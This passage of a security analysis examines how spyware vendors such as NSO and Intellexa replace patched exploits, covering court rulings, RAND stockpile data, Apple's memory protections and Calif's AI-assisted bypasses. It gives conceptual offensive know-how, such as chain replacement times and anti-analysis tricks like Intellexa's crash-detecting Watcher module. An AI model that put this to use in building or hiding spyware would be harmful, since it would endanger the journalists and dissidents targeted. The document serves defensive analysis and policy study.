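Eden got past WhatsApp's 2018 updates by using its relay servers, which probably hurt NSO in court as well. A Californian court can hear a case against an Israeli company only if the company has aimed its conduct at California. NSO argued that WhatsApp's signaling servers, which set up a connection between users, were all elsewhere and that only some of the relay servers were in the state. But Eden had to use the relays. WhatsApp counted at least 176 connections to its US relay servers in ten days of May 2019, 43 of them through California, according to Just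 Security's *Spyware Company NSO Group Faces Setbacks in Attempts to Avoid US Lawsuits*. Hamilton relied on those 43 and, as a sanction for withholding the source code, treated NSO's use of the Californian servers as deliberate. The relays gave the court much of what it needed, though the case might have survived without them, since WhatsApp also claimed that NSO had leased a server in California.

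### What the judgment cost

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had requested in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* by Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm. The punitive damages were 376 times the compensatory damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensatory amount, and issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp (News Ghana's *WhatsApp Moves to Jail NSO After Fresh Pegasus Attacks* gives the month for both rulings).

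| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp's compensatory damages | $0.44 million |
| Punitive damages, jury's award | $167 million |
| Punitive damages after the reduction | about $4 million |
| Standard price of Pegasus for a European government, 15 devices at a time, 2018 to 2020 | $7 million |
| Extra charge for hacking phones abroad | $1 million to $2 million |
| NSO's yearly spending on installation methods | tens of millions |

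The jury's award would have paid for several years of NSO's exploit development. The reduced total of about $4.4 million is less than what one European government paid for a standard licence. Even if the "tens of millions" NSO spent on vectors each year was only $20 million, the reduced total would cover less than three months of that spending. Before the reduction, WhatsApp had warned in its motion for the injunction that damages alone risked being "little more than a speeding ticket".

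NSO's exploit budget also shows that the patches cost NSO money. According to The Record, Gazneli testified that the company used money from its private-equity owner, Francisco Partners, to develop the WhatsApp vectors. WhatsApp's compensatory damages, which were under half a million dollars, presumably reflect what it spent investigating and repairing the breach. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NSO's budget of tens of millions covered vectors for every platform and the damages leave out WhatsApp's ordinary security work. But they suggest that WhatsApp's fixes were cheap relative to NSO's replacements.

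According to Singh (2026), in *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*, NSO seemed to fear the injunction more than the money and warned that it could put the company out of business. This makes sense, because an order not to use WhatsApp at all applies to every flaw, including those nobody has found. A company that obeys it can't switch to a spare exploit, as it could after a patch. WhatsApp also asked the court to make NSO delete its modified app and any other code that uses Meta's platforms. Patches can't remove tools like these, and NSO had reused them to turn Heaven into Eden.

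The injunction binds only NSO and protects only WhatsApp. It does not stop other spyware vendors from buying or building their own way into WhatsApp, or NSO from attacking phones by other routes. At the 2025 trial, NSO conceded that Pegasus could still compromise both iOS and Android devices.

The legal response also came very late. Hamilton's liability ruling came more than five years after the lawsuit was filed, and the injunction about six years after. NSO was still using Erised after the suit was filed in October 2019, and all three vectors had long stopped working by the time of the ruling, so a legal response this slow can deter future attacks but cannot shorten a current one.

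NSO suffered another non-technical setback sooner, in 2021, when the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American companies from supplying it. According to Just Security, NSO spent over a million dollars in one year lobbying Congress to reverse this, so the listing presumably hurt the company. However, the law article *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026), which uses NSO as its case study, concludes that neither domestic regulation nor international norms have meaningfully constrained such companies.

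### The contempt ruling of October 2026

The injunction was first tested in June 2026, when WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaching it. WhatsApp said it had disrupted an attempt to get users to click malicious links to outside websites, and had removed test accounts and groups that NSO had created. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports fewer than 10 targets, most in Jordan and Lebanon. One link imitated the website of the news channel France 24. WhatsApp learned of the campaign from people who had received the messages, and said no device was compromised.

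If the allegation is true, sending links looks like a big step down from Eden, which reached about 1,400 devices in 2019 without needing a click. Links that lead outside WhatsApp don't require a flaw in WhatsApp, but they do require the target to make a mistake, and they leave a message that the target can report. I would not credit the injunction with this change, since WhatsApp had blocked Erised years before the order. NSO may also have a better vector that WhatsApp hasn't noticed. A campaign discovered through its targets' complaints is little evidence about campaigns whose targets see nothing.

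Hamilton denied WhatsApp's contempt motion on 16 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reported that WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with technical and behavioral signs that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how he recognised them, because NSO could use the details to avoid detection in future. Hamilton called this a calculated risk and held that WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence. Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*, reports that Hamilton also denied the motion because the order barred NSO from creating new accounts but didn't specifically ban it from using those it already had. WhatsApp could ask for clearer wording. NSO has appealed against the injunction, and the appeal was still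 pending in June 2026.

To punish an attacker for rebuilding, a company has to prove who did it, and the proof may show the attacker how to rebuild more quietly. Apple faced this problem in its own suit against NSO and dropped the case in September 2024, saying that continuing risked exposing vital security information. Most of NSO's targets cannot even reach the stage of producing evidence. By the time Hamilton ruled in 2024, courts had dismissed suits by Salvadoran journalists, by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean, all because the cases had too weak a connection to the United States. Villegas Bravo (2025), in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*, argues that the WhatsApp case should make such suits easier to bring, because it showed that NSO's witnesses can testify in California after all.

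## Where replacement exploits come from: a private stockpile and the maker of Predator

An attacker can replace a lost link quickly if they hold a spare, can build a new exploit within a few weeks, or can buy one. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, as with the replacement Chrome exploit that appeared within nine days in October 2020. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had unusually direct evidence of the first two because they studied a private group's stock of exploits. The evidence about buying comes mostly from spyware companies. The case with the clearest timing is Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, which lost its Chrome exploits in April 2023 and took about 45 days to replace them.

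### A private stock of 207 exploits

Most studies of zero-days rely on flaws that are already public, so they tell us little about the ones attackers keep secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the exploits of a private research group they call BUSBY. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the group's members as active in the grey and white markets, which roughly means that they deal with governments and software makers rather than criminals. The group developed 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which underlying flaws had since become public and worked out how long the flaws stayed secret.

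The main figures come from *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, RAND's 2017 press release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, and the security news site Threatpost.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Average life of a flaw | 6.9 years |
| Shortest-lived quarter of flaws | under 1.5 years |
| Longest-lived quarter of flaws | over 9.5 years |
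| Share of a stockpile that outsiders also find within a year | about 5.7% |
| Median time to build a working exploit | 22 days |
| Share of exploits built within 30 days | 71% |
| Longest time to build one | 2.5 years |

The 22 days start once the group has a usable flaw. An attacker who has to find one first will need more time, and the search may well take longer than writing the exploit. But an attacker can keep a flaw in reserve without writing the exploit, and 22 days is then a fair guess at the time needed to replace that link.

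The model in the first section assumed that links break at random and at a steady rate. Under that assumption, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter of these flaws die within 2.0 years and a quarter last longer than 9.6. RAND's figures of 1.5 and 9.5 are close to this, so the assumption looks reasonable for flaws that sit in a stockpile. It also implies that an old spare is about as likely to survive the next year as a new one.

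Keeping spares therefore requires fewer new exploits than the first section suggested. The estimate there was about six a year for an attacker with a three-link chain and one spare for each link, assuming that spares break as often as exploits in use. If spares last 6.9 years on average, an attacker holding three loses one about every 2.3 years. After building the first three spares, the attacker then needs about 3.4 new exploits a year, only 14% more than an attacker who keeps no spares. A software maker that fixes whatever flaws it happens to find will rarely fix the ones a particular attacker is holding.

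### How far to trust the RAND figures

These data come from one group of skilled people, and Ablon cautions in her slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the results apply only to similar collections. The data end in 2016, and browsers and phones have gained many mitigations since then, so an exploit for a current iPhone probably takes much longer to build than the median. The 2.5-year case suggests that some exploits were very hard to build even before those mitigations.

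The 5.7% is the least certain figure. To measure how often two people find the same flaw, you need to know when each found it. Flashpoint, a security company, points out that RAND would have known when the first person found a flaw but usually not when the second did. At best, it would have known when someone reported the flaw to the software maker. RAND suggested that private exploit developers may look for different flaws from those that other researchers publish, which would keep the overlap low.

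The rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year also doesn't fit neatly with the average life of 6.9 years. If flaws died only through rediscovery, that rate would give an average life of about 17 years. Either many flaws die for other reasons, such as a rewrite of the code around them, or the two figures measure rather different things. The Intercept (2017) reported that the overlap was 40% in another view of the same data. A rate of 5.7% a year adds up to about that much over nine years, so the 40% and 5.7% figures may be compatible.

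A separate RAND study of publicly listed flaws found shorter lives. Flaws in infrastructure software lasted longer on average than those in other categories, at 1,115 and 1,078 days for the two kinds the study distinguished. That is about three years, less than half of BUSBY's average. Even at that rate, an attacker with three spares would lose only about one a year.

Ablon and Bogart concluded that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target". They add that the price can rise a lot once the attacker pays for test equipment and for keeping the exploit working on several versions, and that most of a zero-day's price reflects scarcity and value rather than labour. Their conclusion probably applies much more to business software than to up-to-date phones.

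### Building faster with AI

AI may have shortened the 22 days, although there is little direct evidence of how much. In March 2026 Charrier and colleagues expected attackers to use AI to find flaws and develop exploits faster. Two months later, Google's researchers linked a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that the exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. It let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw before the group could start the mass attack it had planned.

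This is a single case, and it doesn't show how long the exploit took to build or what it cost. The flaw was a logic error, an exception a developer had written that contradicted the program's login rules. Exploits for such flaws don't have to defeat memory protections, so the case is weak evidence about browsers and phones. The next section describes one of the few published timings for a harder target, a Mac exploit that took five days.

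AI probably helps attackers without spare exploits more than those with them. An attacker with a finished spare can already replace a patched link in days, so faster building mostly saves it work on the next spare. An attacker who has to start from a known flaw might cut R from three weeks to a few days. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Help Net Security that criminals tend to use a zero-day in one fast burst because their extortion soon exposes them. For these criminals, the time to build the first exploit matters more than the time to replace it.

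Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, as Charrier and colleagues note. If software makers find many more of their own flaws, spare exploits will stop working sooner than RAND's data suggest, and its figure of 5.7% a year will be much too low. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

### Buying exploits

Attackers who can't build an exploit fast enough can often buy one. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) describes the trade as a supply chain. Independent researchers find flaws and write exploits, brokers resell them, spyware vendors combine them with an implant (the program that spies on the phone) and a control system, and governments buy the finished product. At the time, Google was tracking about 40 spyware vendors. Many have their own exploit developers and also buy from outsiders. Variston, a Spanish vendor, bought an Italian firm that researched vulnerabilities.

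Some spyware vendors visibly rely on exploits from outside. Epeius, made by the Italian company Cy4Gate, sends details of the infected phone to a server, which returns the right exploit for taking full control of that model. It uses two exploit frameworks, and Google thinks this may mean two suppliers. Another Italian vendor, RCS Lab, put six exploits for the same step into one fake iPhone app to cover different models. Two were zero-days. The other four were n-days that relied on exploits other people had already published, so RCS Lab got much of its coverage with little work of its own.

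Buying from a common supplier has a disadvantage. Google's list of zero-days by vendor has the same Android flaw under Intellexa, NSO Group and Wintego, and the same Chrome flaw under two others. The list doesn't show whether they bought the exploits from one seller or found the flaws separately. Either way, when defenders catch one company's attack and patch the flaw, they also break the other companies' chains. BUSBY's low overlap may therefore be too optimistic a guide for an attacker who buys its spares.

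State-backed groups have other sources. Charrier and colleagues suggest that Chinese espionage groups are getting better at sharing exploits with one another, since more groups now exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. They also describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese attackers stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code. The attackers could search that code for new flaws in the victims' products and exploit them in later intrusions.

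### Intellexa's 45 days without a Chrome exploit

Tal Dilian, who had earlier founded a surveillance company that merged with NSO, set up Intellexa in 2019 as an alliance of several firms. One of them, Cytrox, makes Predator, which infects both Android phones and iPhones. Google says Intellexa sold a set of five Chrome and Android zero-days to at least eight governments, including those of Egypt, Greece and Indonesia.

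An Intellexa offer from 2021 priced the basic package at €8 million for up to ten infected phones at a time. It included a one-year guarantee that Intellexa would replace any exploit in the chain that a patch broke. A delay in replacing an exploit can also affect phones the customer has already infected, because the basic package did not keep the spyware on a phone after a restart. Persistence was an option that many customers skipped, planning instead to infect the target again when necessary, which requires a working chain. *How Intellexa’s Predator Spyware Hacked an Angolan Journalist’s iPhone* (2026) describes a journalist in Angola who removed Predator in 2024 by rebooting his phone a few hours after he had clicked the link.

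Google tested the guarantee on 14 April 2023, when it patched two Chrome flaws that Intellexa's customers were using in a chain. The customers' activity fell for more than 40 days, then jumped at the end of May, when Intellexa released an exploit for the new version of Chrome. Google estimates that Intellexa needed about 45 days to respond. Google quickly discovered the new exploit, fixed the flaw within four days and released the patch on 5 June, so customers could use the exploit for less than a week.

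The chain therefore worked against updated Chrome browsers for less than 7 of the 52 days between the two patches, or under 14%. That is far below any row in the first section's table. But this window makes Intellexa look less successful, because it starts on the day the old chain broke and leaves out the time when that chain worked. Customers could also still attack iPhones or phones without the update, which may be why Google describes a dip in activity and not a halt.

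Under RAND's figures, a chain with a 22-day rebuild would work 97% of the time, because three links that last 6.9 years each would break about once every 28 months between them. Most of the difference from Intellexa's chain comes from how long the exploits last rather than how long they take to replace. If Intellexa's chain had broken only every 28 months, it would still have worked 95% of the time with a 45-day gap. With a 22-day rebuild and an exploit that lasts a week, it would have worked only 24% of the time. Exploits can last for years in a stockpile, but the second Chrome exploit lasted days because Google was watching for it.

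It isn't clear whether Intellexa built or bought the replacement. Google says in one place that Intellexa took 45 days to "develop and deploy" the exploit, and in another that the company was "re-acquiring" Chrome exploits. Intellexa had also lost two links at once, including a sandbox escape, which probably lengthened the gap.

### Does patching raise the vendors' costs?

Google uses this case to argue that patching forces spyware vendors to spend more time and money. Exploit chains are expensive to develop, and each patch makes some of that work useless. A vendor that can't deliver a working chain may break its contract and not get paid.

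Google could see customers' activity fall and recover, so its evidence about how long a patch disrupts them is good. Its evidence about money is weaker because it offers no figures. A vendor that guarantees replacements has presumably included the expected cost of replacing patched exploits in its price. If so, governments pay that cost in advance, and patching hurts the vendor only when exploits break more often than it planned for. The court record on NSO does suggest that the costs are large, since the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to infect phones. Google also has an interest in the argument, as the maker of Chrome, and it picked an example in which its own researchers did very well.

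How far a patch sets back an attacker also depends on how many spare exploits it makes useless. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an NSO chain called FORCEDENTRY that infected iPhones through a message, without a click. It sent files to a less protected part of the phone that accepted more than 20 file types. A flaw in the code for any of those types could have served as the first link, so NSO had many possible replacements. Apple moved the processing into a stricter sandbox in iOS 15, and cut down the list of types in an update for phones still on iOS 14. Any spare flaws NSO had for that route would have lost most of their value at once, a much bigger setback than a fix for the one flaw.

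### Protecting the supply, and the effect of sanctions

Most exploits in use are lost because someone discovers them, so vendors try to avoid discovery. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an Intellexa iPhone chain installs a module called Watcher before the main spyware. Watcher looks for crashes and anything else suspicious on the phone, and stops the attack if it finds something. This keeps the later parts of the chain away from researchers who set up a phone as a trap. Variston sent its targets links that worked only once, which makes it hard for a researcher to collect the exploit afterwards.

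These precautions help but don't always work. In September 2023 Google and Citizen Lab caught Intellexa's spyware targeting an Egyptian opposition politician who had announced he would run for president. Google's list of zero-days links three iPhone flaws from 2023 to Intellexa, and the chain with the Watcher module used all three. Google believes Intellexa acquired the exploits that start its iPhone chains from outside, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025). Intellexa also has its own framework for exploiting various V8 flaws in Chrome. If Google is right, Intellexa buys some links and does at least part of the work on others itself, so losing one supplier would not necessarily stop it.

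The United States sanctioned Intellexa in March and September 2024, and Greece fined it. In December 2025 Google published a report on the company called "Sanctioned but Still Spying". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) reproduces its opening. Google thought Intellexa was evading the restrictions and thriving. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google linked the company to at least 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days its researchers had documented since 2021.

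The count of 15 can't show whether the sanctions slowed Intellexa's supply of exploits, because most of the period it covers came before them. Subtracting the earlier figure doesn't help either, because Google had already attributed 18 zero-days to Intellexa in its February 2024 list (15 in Google's own products and Android, and three in Apple's). The two lists must therefore count different things. A better test would compare how long Intellexa took to replace a lost exploit before and after 2024, but Google has given only one such figure, 45 days in 2023.

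US sanctions may have only a small effect. They make it risky to do business with a sanctioned company, but an exploit seller outside the United States may not care, and Intellexa consists of many companies in several countries. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* traced deliveries of its products through a company connected to a Czech group of firms, and found importers in Kazakhstan and the Philippines. In late February 2026, a Greek court convicted three Intellexa executives and a businessman, according to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time*. The convictions may have more effect than the sanctions, since a company can move its business to a new firm more easily than it can replace its founders. However, the US Treasury has lifted its sanctions on three other Intellexa executives.

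### Exploits that survive the patch

Exploits can still be useful after the flaws they target are patched. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers used Mongolian government websites to deliver exploits for flaws that already had patches. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, attributes the campaign, with some caution, to APT29, a group backed by the Russian government. The iPhone exploit used the "exact same trigger" as one of Intellexa's, SecurityWeek reported, and another exploit matched one of NSO's. Google doesn't know how the attackers got the exploits. They may have bought them, stolen them or rebuilt them from public descriptions.

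This gave the Russian group a chain without the cost of a zero-day, as long as enough visitors had phones with outdated software. The exploit failed against iPhones running the current software. The patch had made the exploits unsuitable for the vendors' most demanding customers, but others could still use them.

Coruna, the iPhone kit with 23 exploits, changed hands at least twice in 2025. A surveillance vendor's customer used it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and then a criminal group in China used it in broad campaigns. Google thinks this suggests an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, and says several groups now have the kit's techniques and can combine them with newly found flaws. This is potentially worse than the spread of the exploits, because a technique that gets past a mitigation works with many flaws and remains useful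 after those flaws are patched.

A more recent iPhone chain spread while some of the flaws it used may still have been unpatched. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups have used the chain in separate campaigns since at least November 2025.

### Why the yearly counts don't measure replacement time

Google has counted between 60 and 100 exploited zero-days a year for about five years, including 90 in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google firmly attributed the first use of 15 of the 2025 zero-days to spyware vendors, 12 to states and nine to criminals. 2025 was the first year that vendors came ahead of state espionage groups.

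Google counts only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and says that every one in its 2025 data now has a patch. Its total is therefore roughly a count of exploits that attackers have lost, and a stable total doesn't show that they replace what they lose. The total leaves out spares and any exploit that nobody has caught, and it will fall if attackers get better at hiding, even if they have as many exploits as before.

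The yearly totals also don't show how long an attacker was out of action. Intellexa's two Chrome chains in the spring of 2023 came 45 days apart and added three flaws to that year's total. The attacker of October 2020 replaced one Chrome flaw with another within nine days and added two flaws to the total for 2020.

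## Apple's attempt to rebuild six exploit chains against new memory protections

Attackers in the earlier cases could often keep most of a chain and replace only the broken part. In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a set of mitigations for its newest phones that makes this much harder. Apple's own attack team had tried to rebuild known exploit chains against MIE and failed every time. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company that sells the phones. In 2026 a small security firm called Calif got past MIE, first on a Mac and later on iPhones, but it did so by building new attacks rather than repairing old ones.

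### Why one memory flaw can replace another

A phone's programs share its memory, and the system gives them pieces of it as needed. Memory corruption happens when a mistake in the code lets a program change memory it should not touch. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of its piece into the next one. In a use-after-free, the program gives a piece back but keeps using it, even though the system may have put something else there. Schneier (2025) notes in *Apple's New Memory Integrity Enforcement* that spyware such as Pegasus tends to rely on these kinds of flaws.

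Apple's account of the project, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, calls these flaws "interchangeable, powerful" and says that known spyware chains against iPhones, Windows and Android all exploit them. They are interchangeable because very different mistakes give the attacker much the same ability to read or change some memory. The rest of the chain starts from that ability and depends little on how the attacker got it. This also explains why the attacker whose Chrome exploits Glazunov studied could switch flaws so often.

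### What MIE does

The first of MIE's three parts is a set of allocators, the parts of the system that hand out memory. Apple's allocators group memory by type, meaning what it is for. Attackers usually want two different types of data to overlap so that the program mistakes one for the other, and grouping by type makes this hard. Apple had already introduced such an allocator for the operating system's core (the kernel) in iOS 15 and one for ordinary programs in iOS 17. But these allocators can only separate memory in 16-kilobyte blocks, which are too large to protect small pieces of the same type from one another.

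Apple protects those small pieces with hardware tags. The system gives each piece a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to requests that carry the same tag. Neighbouring pieces get different tags, which stops overflows, and a piece gets a new tag when the system reuses it, which stops most use-after-free attacks. If the tags don't match, the program crashes and the system records the event. The chip designer Arm published the original version of this technique in 2019 as a way to find bugs. Apple judged it too weak as a defence and worked with Arm on a stronger version, released in 2022. In Apple's version, the processor checks the tag before it allows access. Checking afterwards slows the processor less but gives an attacker a short time to act.

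The third part keeps the tags secret, since an attacker who can learn or guess a tag can get past the check. Processors can leak secrets through small differences in timing, and researchers have used such a leak to defeat the tags on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says its chips don't have that leak. It estimates that an attacker using another type of leak would typically need 25 or more separate instances of it to succeed over 95% of the time, unless one of them is related to the flaw being exploited.

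These protections are always on in the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, and cover the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Older iPhones have the allocators but lack the hardware for the tags, so an attacker who can't break into a new phone may still be able to attack a target who has an old one.

The crashes MIE causes may matter as much as the attacks it blocks. Each failed attempt leaves a record that could reveal the flaw, and spyware vendors worry about this, since Intellexa's Watcher module stops an attack when it notices crashes. MIE would then make chains break more often as well as take longer to rebuild.

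### The rebuilding test

Apple's attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. It took exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems and tried to adapt them to work against MIE. These old chains alone would have been too easy a test, because attackers would adapt to the protection. The team therefore also chose some more recent flaws that it expected to have the best chance of surviving MIE, and listed every way of exploiting each one.

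Apple says it could not rebuild any of the chains, even with substantial effort. Normally it could have replaced a flaw that MIE blocked with a new one, but MIE blocked so many steps that no replacement restored a chain. The few remaining effects of memory corruption were too unreliable to build on. Apple's published chart of six real chains marks the steps that the allocators, the tags or both block.

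Apple's explanation for this result is that attackers meet MIE early in the chain, when they can't yet do much and have only a few routes open to them. A chain that gets through has to be built around the peculiarities of one of those routes. If a patch closes that route, Apple says, most of the other parts can't be reused and the attacker has to start again "with entirely new bugs". The attacker might then lose three exploits, instead of the one they would lose on an unprotected phone.

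Apple doesn't say how many chains it tried, how many recent flaws it examined, or how many people worked on rebuilding the chains and for how long. Even if the six charted chains were a random sample, six failures out of six would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The attack team had also spent five years finding weaknesses in MIE for Apple to fix. By then it had probably used up most of its ideas, so its failure is weaker evidence that people with different ideas would fail.

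The test also supports only part of Apple's explanation. It shows that old chains don't work against MIE. Apple predicts that a patch would force an attacker to replace a whole chain built for MIE, but it had no such chain to test this on. It says only that breaking one step is "often" enough, and gives no figure for the extra cost to attackers. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said that Apple believes chains will become "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain", according to SecurityWeek.

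### Calif's Mac exploit

Apple also put MIE into the M5, the chip in its latest MacBooks. In May 2026 Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt the Mac's kernel memory despite MIE. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined Calif on 27 April, and Josh Maine built the tooling. They had a working exploit by 1 May. It used two flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

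Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped Calif find the flaws and assisted throughout the work on the exploit. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past a mitigation as new as MIE without human help "can be tricky", so Calif's experts helped with that part. This seems plausible, but nobody measured how the work was divided or compared the same team working without the model, so we can't tell how many days it saved.

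The six days from 25 April to 1 May also exclude Calif's work before 25 April. Calif was already exploring how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging when it found this attack by accident. Both the six days and RAND's median of 22 days to build an exploit start once the flaw is known, so they are roughly comparable, although Calif's figure comes from a single success it chose to publish and RAND's comes from a whole stockpile.

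Calif delivered its report to Apple in person and held back the details until Apple had fixed the flaws. On 23 May, ironPeak's blog post *Pardon MIE?* (2026) suggested that Apple had already shipped a related fix. But Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, list two other flaws and say that Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6. They published this on 27 July, the date that Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) gives for the matching iPhone update. Apple therefore took between 65 and 87 days to release the fixes. An attacker who had found the same flaws could have used the exploit for at least that long, whereas the replacement Chrome exploit of October 2020 lasted at most 12 days. Apple probably had less reason to hurry because nobody was known to be using Calif's exploit.

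### What the Mac exploit refutes

Apple tested whether attackers could restore existing chains by swapping in new flaws. Calif wrote a new exploit, so its work didn't contradict Apple's result. Calif could also already run programs on the Mac it attacked. On a phone, that would roughly correspond to the last link of a chain, after a remote attacker has taken over an app and escaped its sandbox. An exploit for that link alone doesn't let anyone break into a phone remotely.

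The exploit weakens the idea that starting again with new flaws takes a long time. Calif did what Apple said attackers would have to do, at least for one link, in about the time it took a very capable attacker to replace a Chrome exploit in 2020.

However, Calif's account also partly supports Apple. Blazakis and colleagues describe their pair of flaws as "especially, though not uniquely, powerful", and Calif says that MIE can be evaded "with the right vulnerabilities". If an attack needs the right flaws, flaws are less interchangeable than they were. The disagreement is about how scarce the right flaws are. MIE reduces the share of memory flaws that attackers can use, but AI increases the number that people find. Calif alone reported 38 to Apple between March and late July. If MIE makes nine out of ten flaws useless and attackers learn to find ten times as many, they have as many usable flaws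 as before.

### The iPhone demonstrations of October and November

By October, Calif had also compromised protected iPhones. On 16 October it demonstrated the attack at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris, on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. The press calls it a jailbreak, meaning that it removes Apple's restrictions from a phone. Menow's *Un iPhone 18 Pro sous iOS 27.0.1 conserve son jailbreak après redémarrage* reports that the attack regained full control after the phone restarted, which is rare. The last public attack to do this was against iOS 9, according to the German report *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*.

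| Date (2026) | Device | What the attacker needs | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Mac with M5 chip, macOS 26.4.1 | The ability to run programs on the Mac | macOS 26.6, by 27 July |
| 16 October | iPhone 18 Pro, iOS 27.0.1 | A file sent by iMessage or Signal | Most flaws fixed in iOS 27.2, 26 October |
| About a week later | iPhone Duo, iOS 27.1, on its first day on sale | Probably the same | Probably the same |
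| 3 November | iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode | The user must accept a file sent from nearby | Unclear |

The dates and the account of delivery by iMessage or Signal come mainly from iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, which also reports no known use of the flaws in real attacks. Menow cautions that the October demonstration doesn't prove that a stranger could take over any iPhone 18 Pro remotely without the owner doing anything. But the demonstration clearly goes further than the Mac result, because the attack starts with a file from outside and ends with full control of the phone.

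Calif hasn't said how long the iPhone attack took to build. Stefan Esser, a security researcher who spoke to the German news site Heise about Calif's work, said that AI had played a part, but Calif hasn't disclosed what the AI did. According to the Russian report *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026), Esser also said that the team had reported the flaws to Apple or soon would, and didn't plan to release a public tool.

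The November demonstration came eight days after Apple's patch. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people at risk from spyware, such as journalists, and its restrictions include blocking most message attachments. Calif's video shows an iPhone in this mode that remained under Calif's control after iOS 27.2 was installed. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Calif can also break into a phone already running iOS 27.2. If it can, Calif either needed none of the flaws Apple had fixed or replaced them within eight days, which would be the first direct evidence against Apple's prediction about patches. If it can't, the patch worked against new attacks but did not remove the attacker from phones already infected.

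The second possibility would still be bad for users, because an attacker whose access survives both restarts and updates keeps control of the phone however long it takes to rebuild the chain, and loses only the ability to infect new phones. Many Predator customers, by contrast, needed a working chain to reinfect a phone after each restart.

### Real attacks on protected iPhones

As of November 2026, no attacker is confirmed to have used a chain against an iPhone protected by MIE. The closest case involves a flaw that Apple fixed in late September in the code that draws graphics and opens PDF files. Help Net Security's *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)* (2026) reports that the flaw may have been used against specific people on versions of iOS before iOS 27. Fadilpašić's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated'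 targeted attacks* (2026) reports that the affected devices include every iPhone since the iPhone 11. The victims could therefore have had an iPhone 17, but Apple hasn't said which models they used or what the other links in the chain were.

Known exploit kits don't work on phones with the new memory protections. Coruna stops at iOS 17.2.1 and DarkSword works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, while the iPhone 17 shipped with iOS 26. But The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) lists iOS 26 fixes for five of DarkSword's six flaws. DarkSword's users therefore had flaws that also existed on the protected phones, some of them still zero-days, but apparently had no version of the kit for those phones.

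That is what we would expect if MIE works, and Calif says that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts both kits. But attackers may have had enough targets on iOS 18, or they might have had a second version that nobody caught. The first public jailbreak for iOS 26 doesn't settle the question either. It took 326 days, as MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports, but it covers only phones with one of two old chips and leaves out many newer phones that lack the memory tags.

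Criminals have kept using the old kits. One version of DarkSword infected an iPhone when an advertisement loaded in Instagram, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). The security company iVerify found about one spyware infection per 900 consumer iPhones it monitored, and three-quarters of its detections involved criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency accounts. When Apple introduced MIE, it said that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from mercenary spyware, which is clearly out of date. MIE hardly matters to these criminals while so many people have older phones or software.

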